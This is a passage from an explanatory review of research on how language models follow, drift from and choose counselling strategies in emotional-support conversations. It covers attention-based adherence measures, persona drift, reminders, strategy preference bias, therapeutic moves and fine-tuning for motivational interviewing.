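*R* is the number of tokens in the reply and *K* the number in the strategy description. *A*(*r*, *k*) is the attention weight from reply token *r* to strategy token *k*, averaged over all the model's attention heads.

They then tried to raise SRA by rearranging the prompt. A chat model normally receives a conversation as a series of user and assistant messages. Six alternative layouts kept only the latest one, three or five messages in that form and moved the rest into the system prompt, either before or after the strategy. The table shows adherence for each layout, with SRA as a multiple of its value under the standard prompt (calculated from the published logarithms).

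| Messages left in the chat | Position of earlier messages | Llama-2 adherence | Llama-2 SRA | Llama-3 adherence | Llama-3 SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (standard prompt) | In the chat | 14.4% | 1.0 | 59.4% | 1.0 |
| Latest five | Before strategy | 17.8% | 1.6 | 65.8% | 1.4 |
| Latest five | After strategy | 20.2% | 1.7 | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| Latest three | Before strategy | 29.4% | 2.5 | 71.1% | 1.8 |
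| Latest three | After strategy | 29.5% | 2.2 | 79.8% | 1.4 |
| Latest one | Before strategy | 76.5% | 3.3 | 81.1% | 3.2 |
| Latest one | After strategy | 71.5% | 3.1 | 82.1% | 2.3 |
| All, after fine-tuning | In the chat | 93.3% | 3.2 | 94.0% | 3.2 |

Leaving only the latest message in the chat raised Llama-2's adherence from 14.4% to more than 70%, although the model still received the whole conversation. For the last row, Madani and colleagues used the "latest one, before strategy" layout to have Llama-2-13B write about 37,000 training replies. They then fine-tuned the two smaller models to give such replies under the standard prompt. This raised Llama-3's adherence by 34.6 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 37.6, which doesn't match its own table.)

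SRA correlated with adherence at 0.94 for Llama-2 and 0.80 for Llama-3. Two of the authors compared 150 pairs of Llama-2 replies for adherence, coherence and naturalness. They tended to prefer the reply with the higher SRA (correlations of 0.80 and 0.82), and the fine-tuned model won 79% of its comparisons.

### Does attention explain drift?

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each appears to come from only eight averages, since recalculating them from the averages in the table gives similar values (0.92 and 0.81). For Llama-3, placing the earlier messages after the strategy instead of before it lowered SRA but raised adherence in all three pairs of layouts. The fine-tuned models had almost the same SRA as the layout that produced their training data, but their adherence was 13 to 17 points higher, so something other than attention must account for that difference.

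Part of the improvement may come from the classifier, which was trained on the same synthetic replies as the fine-tuned models. Madani and colleagues found it 93.6% accurate, but they checked it only on the fine-tuned models' replies, and by confirming or rejecting its labels. Its accuracy on the original models' replies is unknown, so the true figure for the original Llama-2 could be well above 14.4%. The classifier doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. GPT-4o, judging both adherence and quality, preferred the fine-tuned Llama-2 in 74% of comparisons and the original in 7%. For Llama-3, the figures were 51% and 14%. The rest were ties.

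The new layouts could also have improved adherence by changing which messages the model treated as its own. Human supporters wrote the earlier replies, usually using other strategies, but the standard prompt presents them as the model's. A model that continues the human supporter's approach will often fail to follow a newly assigned strategy. Moving the earlier messages into the system prompt turns them into background information, which could improve adherence whether or not attention matters.

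In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) gave four Gemma and Llama models scripted conversations of up to 50 turns with an easily checked instruction, such as to respond in bullet points. The assistant's earlier replies all followed the instruction in some scripts and all broke it in others. This affected compliance more than whether the instruction appeared once at the start, in every turn or not at all. When the earlier replies had followed the instruction, the two smaller models complied about as well without seeing it. A counselling model told not to give advice may therefore be more likely to give it again after doing so once, because its earlier reply serves as an example.

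A better test of the attention explanation is to change attention directly. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) presents a method that increases a model's attention to the instruction whenever it falls too low, which improved instruction following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Robinette and colleagues tried a similar method that calculates attention to the instruction and to the rest of the conversation separately, then mixes the results with 60% of the weight on the instruction. Average compliance rose from 46% to 83% for Gemma 2-27B but fell from 57% to 41% for Gemma 7B, largely because the smaller model began to avoid answering questions. Increasing attention to the instruction can evidently affect adherence, but it does not always improve it.

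Attention to the prompt should also fall simply because the conversation gets longer. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that if a model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be inversely proportional to the length of the text. A 100-token instruction would receive 10% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation but 1% in a 10,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly an instruction loses influence.

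*DIAL* (2026) suggests that attention is not the whole explanation. Its method steers the model at every token instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt, so there is no instruction for the model to lose track of. The steering still had less effect in later turns than when the same requests came alone. Training on long texts reduced the problem, so models may drift partly because they have had little training in behaving consistently in long conversations.

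### From one turn to ten

A therapist or developer usually wants the model to follow the strategy for a whole conversation. If turns were independent, a model with 94% adherence per turn would follow the strategy for ten turns in a row about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), and a model with 59.4% adherence would do so about 0.5% of the time. These ten-turn figures are calculated, because Madani and colleagues tested only one reply at each cut-off point.

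Lapses probably cluster in certain conversations, because a model that starts well has good examples to continue from, and one that slips early has bad ones. This clustering would make perfect conversations more common than if turns were independent. If a model follows the strategy on 94% of turns, 40% of its ten-turn conversations could be perfect, with one lapse in each of the others, or 94% could be, with the model failing on every turn of the rest. With an average of 59.4%, the share of perfect conversations could be anywhere from zero to 59.4%. A developer therefore needs to know how lapses are distributed as well as how common they are.

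The calculation also assumes that adherence stays constant, whereas drift would make later turns worse. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. They had three open-weight models play customers with a goal, and measured how far each model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. A large gap also tended to shrink on the next turn, which they take as evidence that something pulls models back towards the goal, but random fluctuation would produce the same pattern. Their conversations were also short, and a model could settle at a level where it still often broke its instructions.

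### Do newer models still drift?

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. More recent models still drift, though tests of them mostly use formatting instructions or assigned characters, not therapeutic strategies.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using instructions that people had given to real chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns. When a model had one instruction from the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%. When the user added instructions one at a time, up to three, the average fall was 63%, and Gemini's was 40%. This matters for a counselling service that specifies a strategy, a tone and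 a length limit, then adds a safety rule halfway through.

When the user replaced the instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level, then declined faster than before. Evidently the models could still follow instructions late in a conversation, so a system that assigns a new strategy every few turns might drift less than one that keeps the same strategy throughout. However, Canaverde and colleagues removed any instruction that LLM judges often disagreed about, which probably excluded most instructions about strategy.

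A role is closer to a strategy, because it also governs how the model behaves towards the other person. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Socratic tutor, which is only useful if it keeps asking questions instead of giving answers. In the paper's experiment, seven models played fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually reverted to how they behaved without a character, and did so faster when users asked for practical help than when they asked about the character. The conversations always stayed within the amount of text the models could take in, so the instruction was available throughout. If a model offers solutions by default, a similar change would make it give advice even when it was told to act as a reflective counsellor.

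A model's default behaviour can itself change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that three models' internal activity moved away from its usual assistant-like pattern when simulated users discussed emotional problems or philosophical questions about AI, but changed little during coding and writing. A counselling model may therefore drift away from its usual helpful manner, and a test based on coding conversations could miss this.

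*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Conversations lasted 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

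Some of this decline could be natural, since a student who has already described losing their homework may not mention it again, and a score based on only the latest four turns would count that as drift. But the decline was much smaller when the model received a correction, so most of it was probably not just a change of subject.

### Do models misunderstand the user?

A model can also fail in a long conversation because it misreads what the user wants. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as coding and mathematics, with the instructions given either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. GPT-5.2 scored more than 90% with complete messages but 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models fill the gaps with guesses about what a typical user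 wants, then take the user's next remark as confirmation.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause of these failures. Adding a tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. When another model instead rewrote the conversation as a single complete request, the score rose to 73.9%. That model used guidelines drawn from earlier failures and successes, so part of the gain may come from them.

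Misunderstanding of this kind can't fully explain drift from a strategy, because the developer normally states the strategy in full at the start. It also can't explain why the models in SEQUOR gradually stopped following clear instructions. But it could explain failures on conditional instructions. For example, imagine a model is told to give advice only with permission, and a client responds to an offer of advice with "I suppose". A model that assumes most people want solutions might take this as permission, whereas a counsellor would check first.

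### Repeating the instruction

Repeating an instruction can help when it loses influence as the conversation grows. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains many requirements, repeating the instruction at the end often restores compliance to 90–100%. In Dongre and colleagues' experiment, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the gap between the tested models and GPT-4.1, though for some models the gap later began to grow again.

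Repeating the instruction can also stop one lapse from leading to others. Robinette and colleagues inserted a single violation near the end of conversations in which the assistant had otherwise complied. In 50-turn conversations, Gemma 2-27B then followed the instruction only 32% of the time. Repeating the instruction after each violation raised this to 76%. For Gemma 7B, repeating it raised compliance only from 58% to 61%, and a longer correction that explained the error and supplied a rewritten reply lowered compliance to 53%. The longer correction often repeated words the model was supposed to avoid. A reminder that quotes a counselling model's unwanted advice might backfire in the same way.

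Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder. Some repeated the full description of the student, and others were two-sentence instructions to keep to it. These came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the judges' score had moved too far from its first value. In a final condition, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

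| Reminder | Timing | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When score moves | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When score moves | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When score moves | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

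Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it. Reminding the model only after it drifted had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the model had already changed by the time the reminder came.

The 87% figure covers only the decline after turn 8, when reminders could first take effect. Even with specific corrections, the score fell by 7.7 points overall. Most of that loss came before the first correction, so starting reminders early would probably help. The monitoring model also received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score. Its corrections may have led the student to display those symptoms without making the portrayal more faithful in other ways.

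On the other hand, the experiment may underestimate how much ordinary repetition can help. Each reminder applied only to the model's next reply, and the fixed schedule had just three. A developer can easily add the strategy to the input before every reply, so the model would have no turns without a reminder in which to drift.

Fine-tuning can also help behaviour last. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates public meetings, how recognisable each speaker was changed between early and late turns by an average of 0.128 with prompting and 0.080 after fine-tuning. But a fine-tuned model may still need reminders. One version of DIAL used a line of text to specify the desired quality. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the model began to lose the quality from the second, even after training on long texts.

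For a therapeutic strategy, a specific correction might read, "Your last two replies offered solutions. Reflect the client's worry about money instead." Writing that correction requires a judge that can distinguish a reflection from advice at every turn, and a mistaken judgment could cause a model that was following the strategy to deviate from it.

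## Which strategies do models favour when they choose for themselves?

When developers don't assign a strategy, models choose one at every turn, and they tend to use a few strategies much more than people do. The strategies they use most vary with the model, the prompt and the situation. For example, models mostly reassured people in one experiment and mostly asked questions in another.

### Reassurance before questions

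In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested three models on 4,833 supporter messages from ESConv. Each model received the conversation before each message and descriptions of the eight strategies, then picked a strategy and wrote a reply. The table compares the models' choices with those of the human supporters.

| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
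| Restatement or paraphrasing | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Others | 5.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT chose affirmation and reassurance for most messages and almost never chose a question. This is a particular problem in the exploration stage, early in a conversation. Most of the eight models in Kang and colleagues' main experiment matched the human supporters less well in this stage than in the later ones.

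GPT-4 picked the same strategy as the human supporter 22.1% of the time and ChatGPT did so 20.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% for picking at random. In most of the mismatches, the model chose reassurance. If the mismatches were just reasonable alternatives, the choices should have been spread across many strategies.

### Measuring the bias

Kang and colleagues measure selection in two ways. The first is *proficiency*, or how well the model matches the human supporters' choices. For each strategy, they calculate an F1 score from precision (*P*, the share of the model's uses that match the human's choice) and recall (*R*, the share of the human's uses that the model matches):

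F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Proficiency is the average of the eight F1 scores (the macro F1) multiplied by 100, so every strategy counts equally, however rare it is. A model that never restates the person's account gets a zero for restatement, which lowers its average as much as a zero for questions would.

The second measure is preference bias. The calculation treats each mismatch as a contest between two strategies. If the human asked a question and the model chose reassurance, then reassurance beat question. The Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rank chess players, gives each strategy *i* a strength *pᵢ* such that:

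P(*i* beats *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

Kang and colleagues scale these strengths so that they average 1, and call them preferences. Preference bias, *B*, is the standard deviation of the preferences across all *N* strategies:

*B* = √(Σ(*pᵢ* − 1)² / *N*)

If a model has a preference of 4.5 for one of eight strategies and 0.5 for each of the other seven, its bias *B* is √((3.5² + 7 × 0.5²) / 8), or 1.32. ChatGPT was close to this, with a preference of 4.49 for affirmation and reassurance and a bias of 1.38. Llama 2-70B spread its choices more evenly and had a bias of 0.47.

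The maximum bias depends on the number of strategies on the list, *N*. If one strategy has all the preference, its strength is *N* and the others have none, which gives a bias of √(*N* − 1). That is 2.65 for eight strategies and 3.87 for sixteen, so values for lists of different lengths are not comparable. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 2.5-7B has a bias of 2.22 on ESConv's eight strategies, which is 84% of the maximum, and 3.87 on a dataset with sixteen, which is the maximum.

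A model can have the maximum bias without always using the same strategy. The calculation excludes cases where the model and the human agree, and counts only which strategy the model chose over the human's when they differ. One strategy therefore gets all the preference if the model sometimes picks it where the human used another, but never picks another where the human used it.

A low bias doesn't show that a model chooses well, either, so preference bias is only informative alongside proficiency. A program that ignored the conversation and drew strategies at random in the same proportions as human supporters would have a bias close to zero, because each strategy would beat each other strategy about as often as it lost. A program that used all eight strategies equally often would have a higher bias because it would overuse the rare ones. With the human proportions in the table, its bias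 would be about 0.47, the same as Llama 2-70B's.

Kang and colleagues found that models were most proficient with the strategies they preferred, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.94. But a model can score higher on a strategy simply because it uses that strategy more. If GPT-4 had picked reassurance for a random 60% of messages, its F1 score for reassurance would have been about 0.28. If it had picked questions for a random 1.4% of messages, its F1 score for questions would have been about 0.03.

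### Can a model correct its own bias?

Kang and colleagues tested a simple remedy called self-refinement, in which ChatGPT wrote feedback on its own reply and then revised it. Its preference bias rose from 1.38 to 1.53, and its proficiency fell from 13.5 to 12.4. Over several rounds, ChatGPT's preference tended to grow for the strategies it already favoured and shrink for the others.

Outside information worked better. Putting four example conversations in the prompt lowered the bias to 0.82, but with more than eight examples it rose again because ChatGPT began to overuse the "others" category. A strategy planner reduced the bias most, to 0.36, and raised proficiency to 21.1. The planner was a small Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on human supporters' labelled choices, balanced so that each strategy appeared equally often.

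With the planner, Llama 2-70B and ChatGPT had identical bias and proficiency because the same planner chose the strategies for both. The bias of 0.36 is therefore the planner's, and both models kept their own preferences. The result also depends on the planner's training, since planners trained on simulated users can increase the bias instead.

Self-refinement doesn't always make the bias worse. Zhou and colleagues, who developed a training method to reduce the bias, also tested self-refinement on two newer models. On ESConv, it lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's bias from 2.22 to 1.16 and Llama 3.1-8B's from 2.34 to 1.36, and both models became more proficient. They had started much closer to the maximum bias than ChatGPT had, so they had more room to improve. With sixteen strategies, both models were at or near the maximum, and self-refinement made almost no difference.

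It is less clear how much the bias affects the quality of replies. Human raters preferred ChatGPT's replies with the planner to its ordinary replies by 61% to 25%, and the rest were ties. The planner also reduced the share of replies scored below 3 out of 5 from 16.7% to 8.0%. Kang and colleagues conclude that reducing the bias is crucial to good support, but the planner also improved proficiency, so either change could explain the better ratings. The raters also preferred the self-refined replies to the ordinary ones, by 50.5% to 24.5%, even though self-refinement had increased the bias.

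Results for more recent models are similar. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and several universities, compared replies from people and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at the same points in 300 support conversations. The researchers sorted the replies into 15 strategies. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people, 71 for Llama models, 76 for Gemini, and 80 for GPT and Claude. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement.

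Raters still chose the model's reply more often than the person's (46.8% to 35.8%). However, they judged one reply at a time, so the test could not show whether reassurance that looks kind in a single reply becomes tiresome when repeated. In an exploratory set of 20 conversations with angry or sceptical people, human supporters were more likely to acknowledge the tension openly, while models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving.

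### Ten therapeutic moves

Models acting as therapists show a different bias. In *Move by Move*, published in August 2026, researchers at the health-care company Sword Health worked with psychologists to define ten "moves", such as asking a question or teaching a skill. Five other licensed psychologists labelled the moves in 868 therapist turns from 19 human sessions, mostly CBT and related methods. A turn could contain more than one move.

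The psychologists' average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.627. Agreement was much lower for some rarer moves, including challenging a belief (0.34) and supporting change (0.19). The researchers then used a DeepSeek model to label the replies in the main experiments. Its labels agreed with the psychologists' about as well as the psychologists agreed with each other.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra each played the therapist in two settings. In the first, the model read a human session up to a given point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the second, it led a whole session with a simulated client. The table shows the share of turns that contained each move, averaged across the three models.

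| Move | What the therapist does | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks for information or detail | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or summarises | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how a problem or treatment works | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
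| Action planning | Agrees a concrete next step | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Challenge | Tests a belief or points out a discrepancy | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Interpretation | Suggests a cause or pattern | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Goal setting | Decides what to work on | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Process alignment | Adjusts the pace or repairs the relationship | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Supporting change | Strengthens hope or motivation | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

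When the models continued human sessions, they asked questions in more than twice as many turns as the therapists did. In one session, a client says they have felt depressed and anxious since their marriage ended, and the therapist proposes starting with the depression. Of the models' 16 alternative replies, 14 only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

The models also rarely used psychoeducation, such as explaining that avoiding a feared situation brings quick relief but keeps the fear going. It appeared in 0.8% of their turns, compared with 5.4% of the therapists'. GPT-5.6 Terra used it more often when it led the session, but the average across the three models was still less than half the human figure.

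The models hardly ever started skill-building exercises themselves, but they carried on with those a therapist had started, which usually take several turns. When continuing human sessions, the models taught or rehearsed skills nearly as often as therapists did, but when leading sessions they did so in only 0.3% of turns. Robinette and colleagues found that models tend to repeat what earlier replies in a conversation did, which could explain the difference. A test in which models only continue human sessions would therefore greatly overestimate how often they teach skills when they lead.

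Some of these differences probably come from the researchers' instructions. The prompt limited each turn to two sentences and one action, which could be a question, a reflection or a proposed focus. The researchers also told the models to explore specifics and allowed a turn to be a single question. These instructions encourage questions and leave little room to explain how panic works or guide someone through an exercise. The researchers did not ask for CBT either, so models that neglected CBT techniques were not failing to follow instructions.

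The difference in shared understanding may also be smaller than it looks. The human sessions were spoken, and the labelling rules counted a lone "okay" as shared understanding. Therapists often say things like this aloud to show they are listening. A model writing text has less reason to, so it would score lower on shared understanding even if it reflected just as often.

### Prompts compared with tools

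The same researchers tried two ways to bring the models' mix of moves closer to the therapists'. First, they listed the ten moves and their descriptions in the system prompt. Second, they offered each move as a *tool*, a function that a model can call by name, normally to do things like search the web or run code. With the tools, the prompt required the model to call at least one move before every reply.

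The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between how often each model and the human therapists used each move.

| Model | No list of moves | Moves listed in prompt | Moves offered as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

Listing the moves in the prompt did little to reduce the average difference, but offering them as tools nearly halved it. The effect of tools varied a lot between models. They removed about three-quarters of the difference for GPT-5.6 Terra but only a fifth for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

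Most of the improvement came from fewer questions and more shared understanding. When models continued human sessions, tools reduced the share of turns with questions from 64.4% to 44.1% and raised the share with shared understanding from 18.2% to 36.4%. Psychoeducation rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%. In sessions that the models led, skill building rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, still well below the therapists' 8.3%, so having a tool for teaching a skill was evidently not enough to make the models use it often.

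A model could match the therapists' overall mix of moves and still use each one at the wrong time. The researchers therefore had the models write four alternative replies at each point and checked whether at least one matched the human therapist's move. They counted a move as the therapist's if at least three of the five psychologists had identified it. At least one reply matched 55% of the time without the tools and 63% with them. Listing the moves in the prompt gave a rate between the two.

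Taking the best of four replies raises the score, because a model that tries four different moves is more likely to find the right one. The tools also helped when the models wrote only one reply, so the gain wasn't just due to greater variety. Still, the 63% is more useful for comparing the two conditions than for estimating how often models choose well.

It isn't clear why the tools worked better. Recent models have been trained heavily to use tools, so they may treat a tool as something to act on and a list as background. But the tools also forced the model to commit to a move before writing, which a list doesn't do. Zeng and Nakano's chatbot likewise persuaded and confronted users much less when it worked out a strategy before each reply. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a model no tools and tell it to name a move before replying. If that worked equally well, a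 developer could get the same benefit from an ordinary prompt.

### Asking for a more varied mix

A developer who wants more variety could also ask the model for it. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, published in November 2026, tests this with synthetic counselling conversations, which developers use to train and evaluate chatbots. It first compares eight synthetic collections with ESConv. The two most common strategies made up 44% of supporter turns in ESConv and between 59% and 94% in the synthetic collections.

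Models' favourite strategies differed between collections and often matched the prompts. In one collection, the counsellor had instructions to use Socratic questions frequently, and 47% of its turns were questions. The researchers' own prompts stressed validation, and affirmation made up 44% to 50% of turns. One of those prompts also included an instruction not to talk about itself, so the counsellor was following instructions when it disclosed nothing about itself.

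The researchers then had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with their original prompt and 100 with an added instruction to vary the counsellor's strategies. GPT-4o wrote both the counsellor's and the client's lines. The new instruction told it not to default to validation, and listed six strategies to use. To measure variety, the researchers used *evenness*. With *pᵢ* for the share of turns that use strategy *i*, and eight possible strategies:

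*J* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln 8

Evenness is 1 if the counsellor uses all eight strategies equally and 0 if it uses only one. ESConv scores 0.89. The new instruction raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.62 to 0.64, and the two most common strategies still made up 78.5% of turns.

This was not quite a fair test of whether GPT-4o could match people. The instruction left out self-disclosure and the "others" category, so even equal use of the six listed strategies would have scored only 0.86. The researchers also put the new instruction straight after one to validate the client's feelings, which may have weakened the new instruction's effect. Still, a model that followed it well should have scored much closer to 0.86 than 0.64.

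Other instructions worked better. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-4o to make the client recover gradually over several turns. They measured the start of recovery as the client's first low-distress turn, which moved from 26% to 38% of the way through the conversation, closer to ESConv's 56%. The share of conversations that ended positively rose from 53% to 58%, compared with 67% in ESConv.

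The researchers repeated the experiments with three newer models. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result with the original prompt first, then the result with an instruction aimed at that measure.

| Model | Evenness of strategies | Start of recovery | Share of improvement in final fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.81 → 0.63 |
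| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.64 → 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| ESConv | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The newer models used a somewhat more even mix of strategies from the start, but asking for variety still had little effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most, closing a quarter of its gap with ESConv.

The instruction affected recovery less consistently than GPT-4o's results suggested. It barely changed the point at which recovery began for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and moved it slightly in the wrong direction for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol started close to the human figure and moved further from it. But in all four models, the instruction brought the share of improvement in the last fifth of the conversation closer to the human figure. The newer models had placed too much of the client's improvement there, and the instruction largely corrected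 this in two of them.

### Why an arc is easier to prescribe than a response

Counselling also depends on how each turn responds to the one before. To measure this, *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* asks how much the counsellor's strategy helps to predict the client's next level of distress, once the client's current level is known. With *X* for the current level, *S* for the strategy and *Y* for the next level, the *conditional mutual information* is:

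*I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *s*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]

The result is measured in bits and is zero if the strategy provides no information. To correct for chance, the researchers shuffled the strategies among turns with the same current distress and at the same stage of the conversation, then subtracted the average shuffled result. This also removes any link that exists only because of timing, such as when suggestions and relief both come near the end.

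In ESConv, the link between the counsellor's strategy and the client's next level of distress is 0.039 bits, which is modest even between people. If high and low distress were otherwise equally likely, knowing the strategy would change the odds to about 62–38. In GPT-4o's conversations, the link was 0.007 bits, equivalent to odds of about 55–45. An instruction to make the client respond to the counsellor's last message raised it to 0.013. In the newer models, it stayed between 0.008 and 0.012. The instruction concerned the emotional quality of the counsellor's message and didn't mention strategies, so it was only an indirect attempt to strengthen this link. But the equivalent measure for the counsellor's emotional tone hardly improved either.

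The researchers conclude that prompts can specify the overall arc of a conversation more easily than how each turn responds to the last. One likely reason is that a model can follow an arc by tracking how far the conversation has gone. The original prompt numbered the messages and divided them into an opening, a long exploration and a closing. The model can therefore follow an instruction to have the client improve gradually in the later part without considering what the counsellor has just said. It can also get individual turns wrong and still produce roughly the right arc.

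A contingent instruction requires a new judgment at every turn, so the model cannot satisfy it with a fixed schedule. It has to decide whether the counsellor's last message suited the client, then make the client feel slightly better if it did, and the same or worse if it didn't. Poor messages may also be too rare for the instruction to have much effect. If the same model writes both speakers and its counsellor is always warm and reasonable, the client has few bad replies to react to.

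Variety doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because the mix of strategies is a property of the whole conversation and yet was hard to change. But the instruction asked the model to choose whichever strategy best suited the moment, so the mix depended on many separate choices. If the model keeps judging that affirmation fits best, it will mostly use affirmation, even though it was told to vary its approach. A developer could get the desired variety by assigning a strategy to each turn in advance, but the strategies would then no longer depend on what the client says.

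## How far does training improve control over strategy?

A developer can train a model to choose strategies better instead of assigning them in advance. Fine-tuning usually makes a model's choices more like those of human supporters, and preference training often brings them closer still. There is much less evidence that training helps a model carry out an assigned strategy, because most researchers have measured only which strategy the model chooses.

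Researchers tried to control generated text through training long before they applied the idea to counselling. In one early method, a developer labels each training text with a *control code*, such as a word for its topic or style, and later puts a code in the prompt to get text of that kind. ArgU controls arguments this way, and Liu and colleagues' ESConv model used its strategy labels similarly. In *classifier-guided decoding*, the language model stays unchanged and a classifier influences the choice of each token, as Zingale and Kalita's discourse parser did. In *attribute-conditioned fine-tuning*, a developer trains the model on texts paired with descriptions of the attribute they should have. Researchers mostly used these methods to control sentiment and topic, not conversational strategy.

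### Imitating example replies

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach motivational interviewing (MI) to three open models that work well in Chinese. They had few Chinese MI sessions to use as training data, so they had GPT-4 rewrite 2,040 ordinary counselling conversations in the style of MI. They trained the models on 2,000 of these and kept 40 for testing.

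Two researchers then played clients who wanted to change habits such as diet, sleep or phone use, and held ten conversations with each model. For comparison, Hu and colleagues translated 30 AnnoMI sessions into Chinese. Two graduate students coded all 60 transcripts with the MITI manual, without knowing which were real. In the table, the technical score covers how well the counsellor handled change talk and sustain talk, and the relational score covers empathy and partnership.

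| Measure | Baichuan2-7B | ChatGLM-4-9B | Llama-3-8B | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score (out of 5) | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Relational score (out of 5) | 3.61 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Complex share of reflections | 31% | 24% | 26% | 37% |
| Reflections per question | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Persuasion without permission, per session | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Exchanges per session | 18.3 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 57.9 |

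The models' overall scores were close to those of the real sessions, but fewer of their reflections were complex. Jha and colleagues found the opposite with larger, prompted models, whose reflections were almost all complex. The difference could come from the coders, the size of the models or the replies that GPT-4 wrote for training.

Hu and colleagues describe persuasion and confrontation as infrequent among both the models and the human counsellors, but the counsellors' real sessions had about three times as many exchanges. Per exchange, the models persuaded without permission five to eight times as often as the counsellors did. The models' turns were about twice as long, but even per word they did so two to four times as often.

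The real sessions may have been an easy standard to match. The researchers sampled them at random from AnnoMI, apparently without excluding its demonstrations of bad counselling. The overall scores also distinguished poorly between conversations, since the coders gave all ten ChatGLM conversations a 4 on all four scales.

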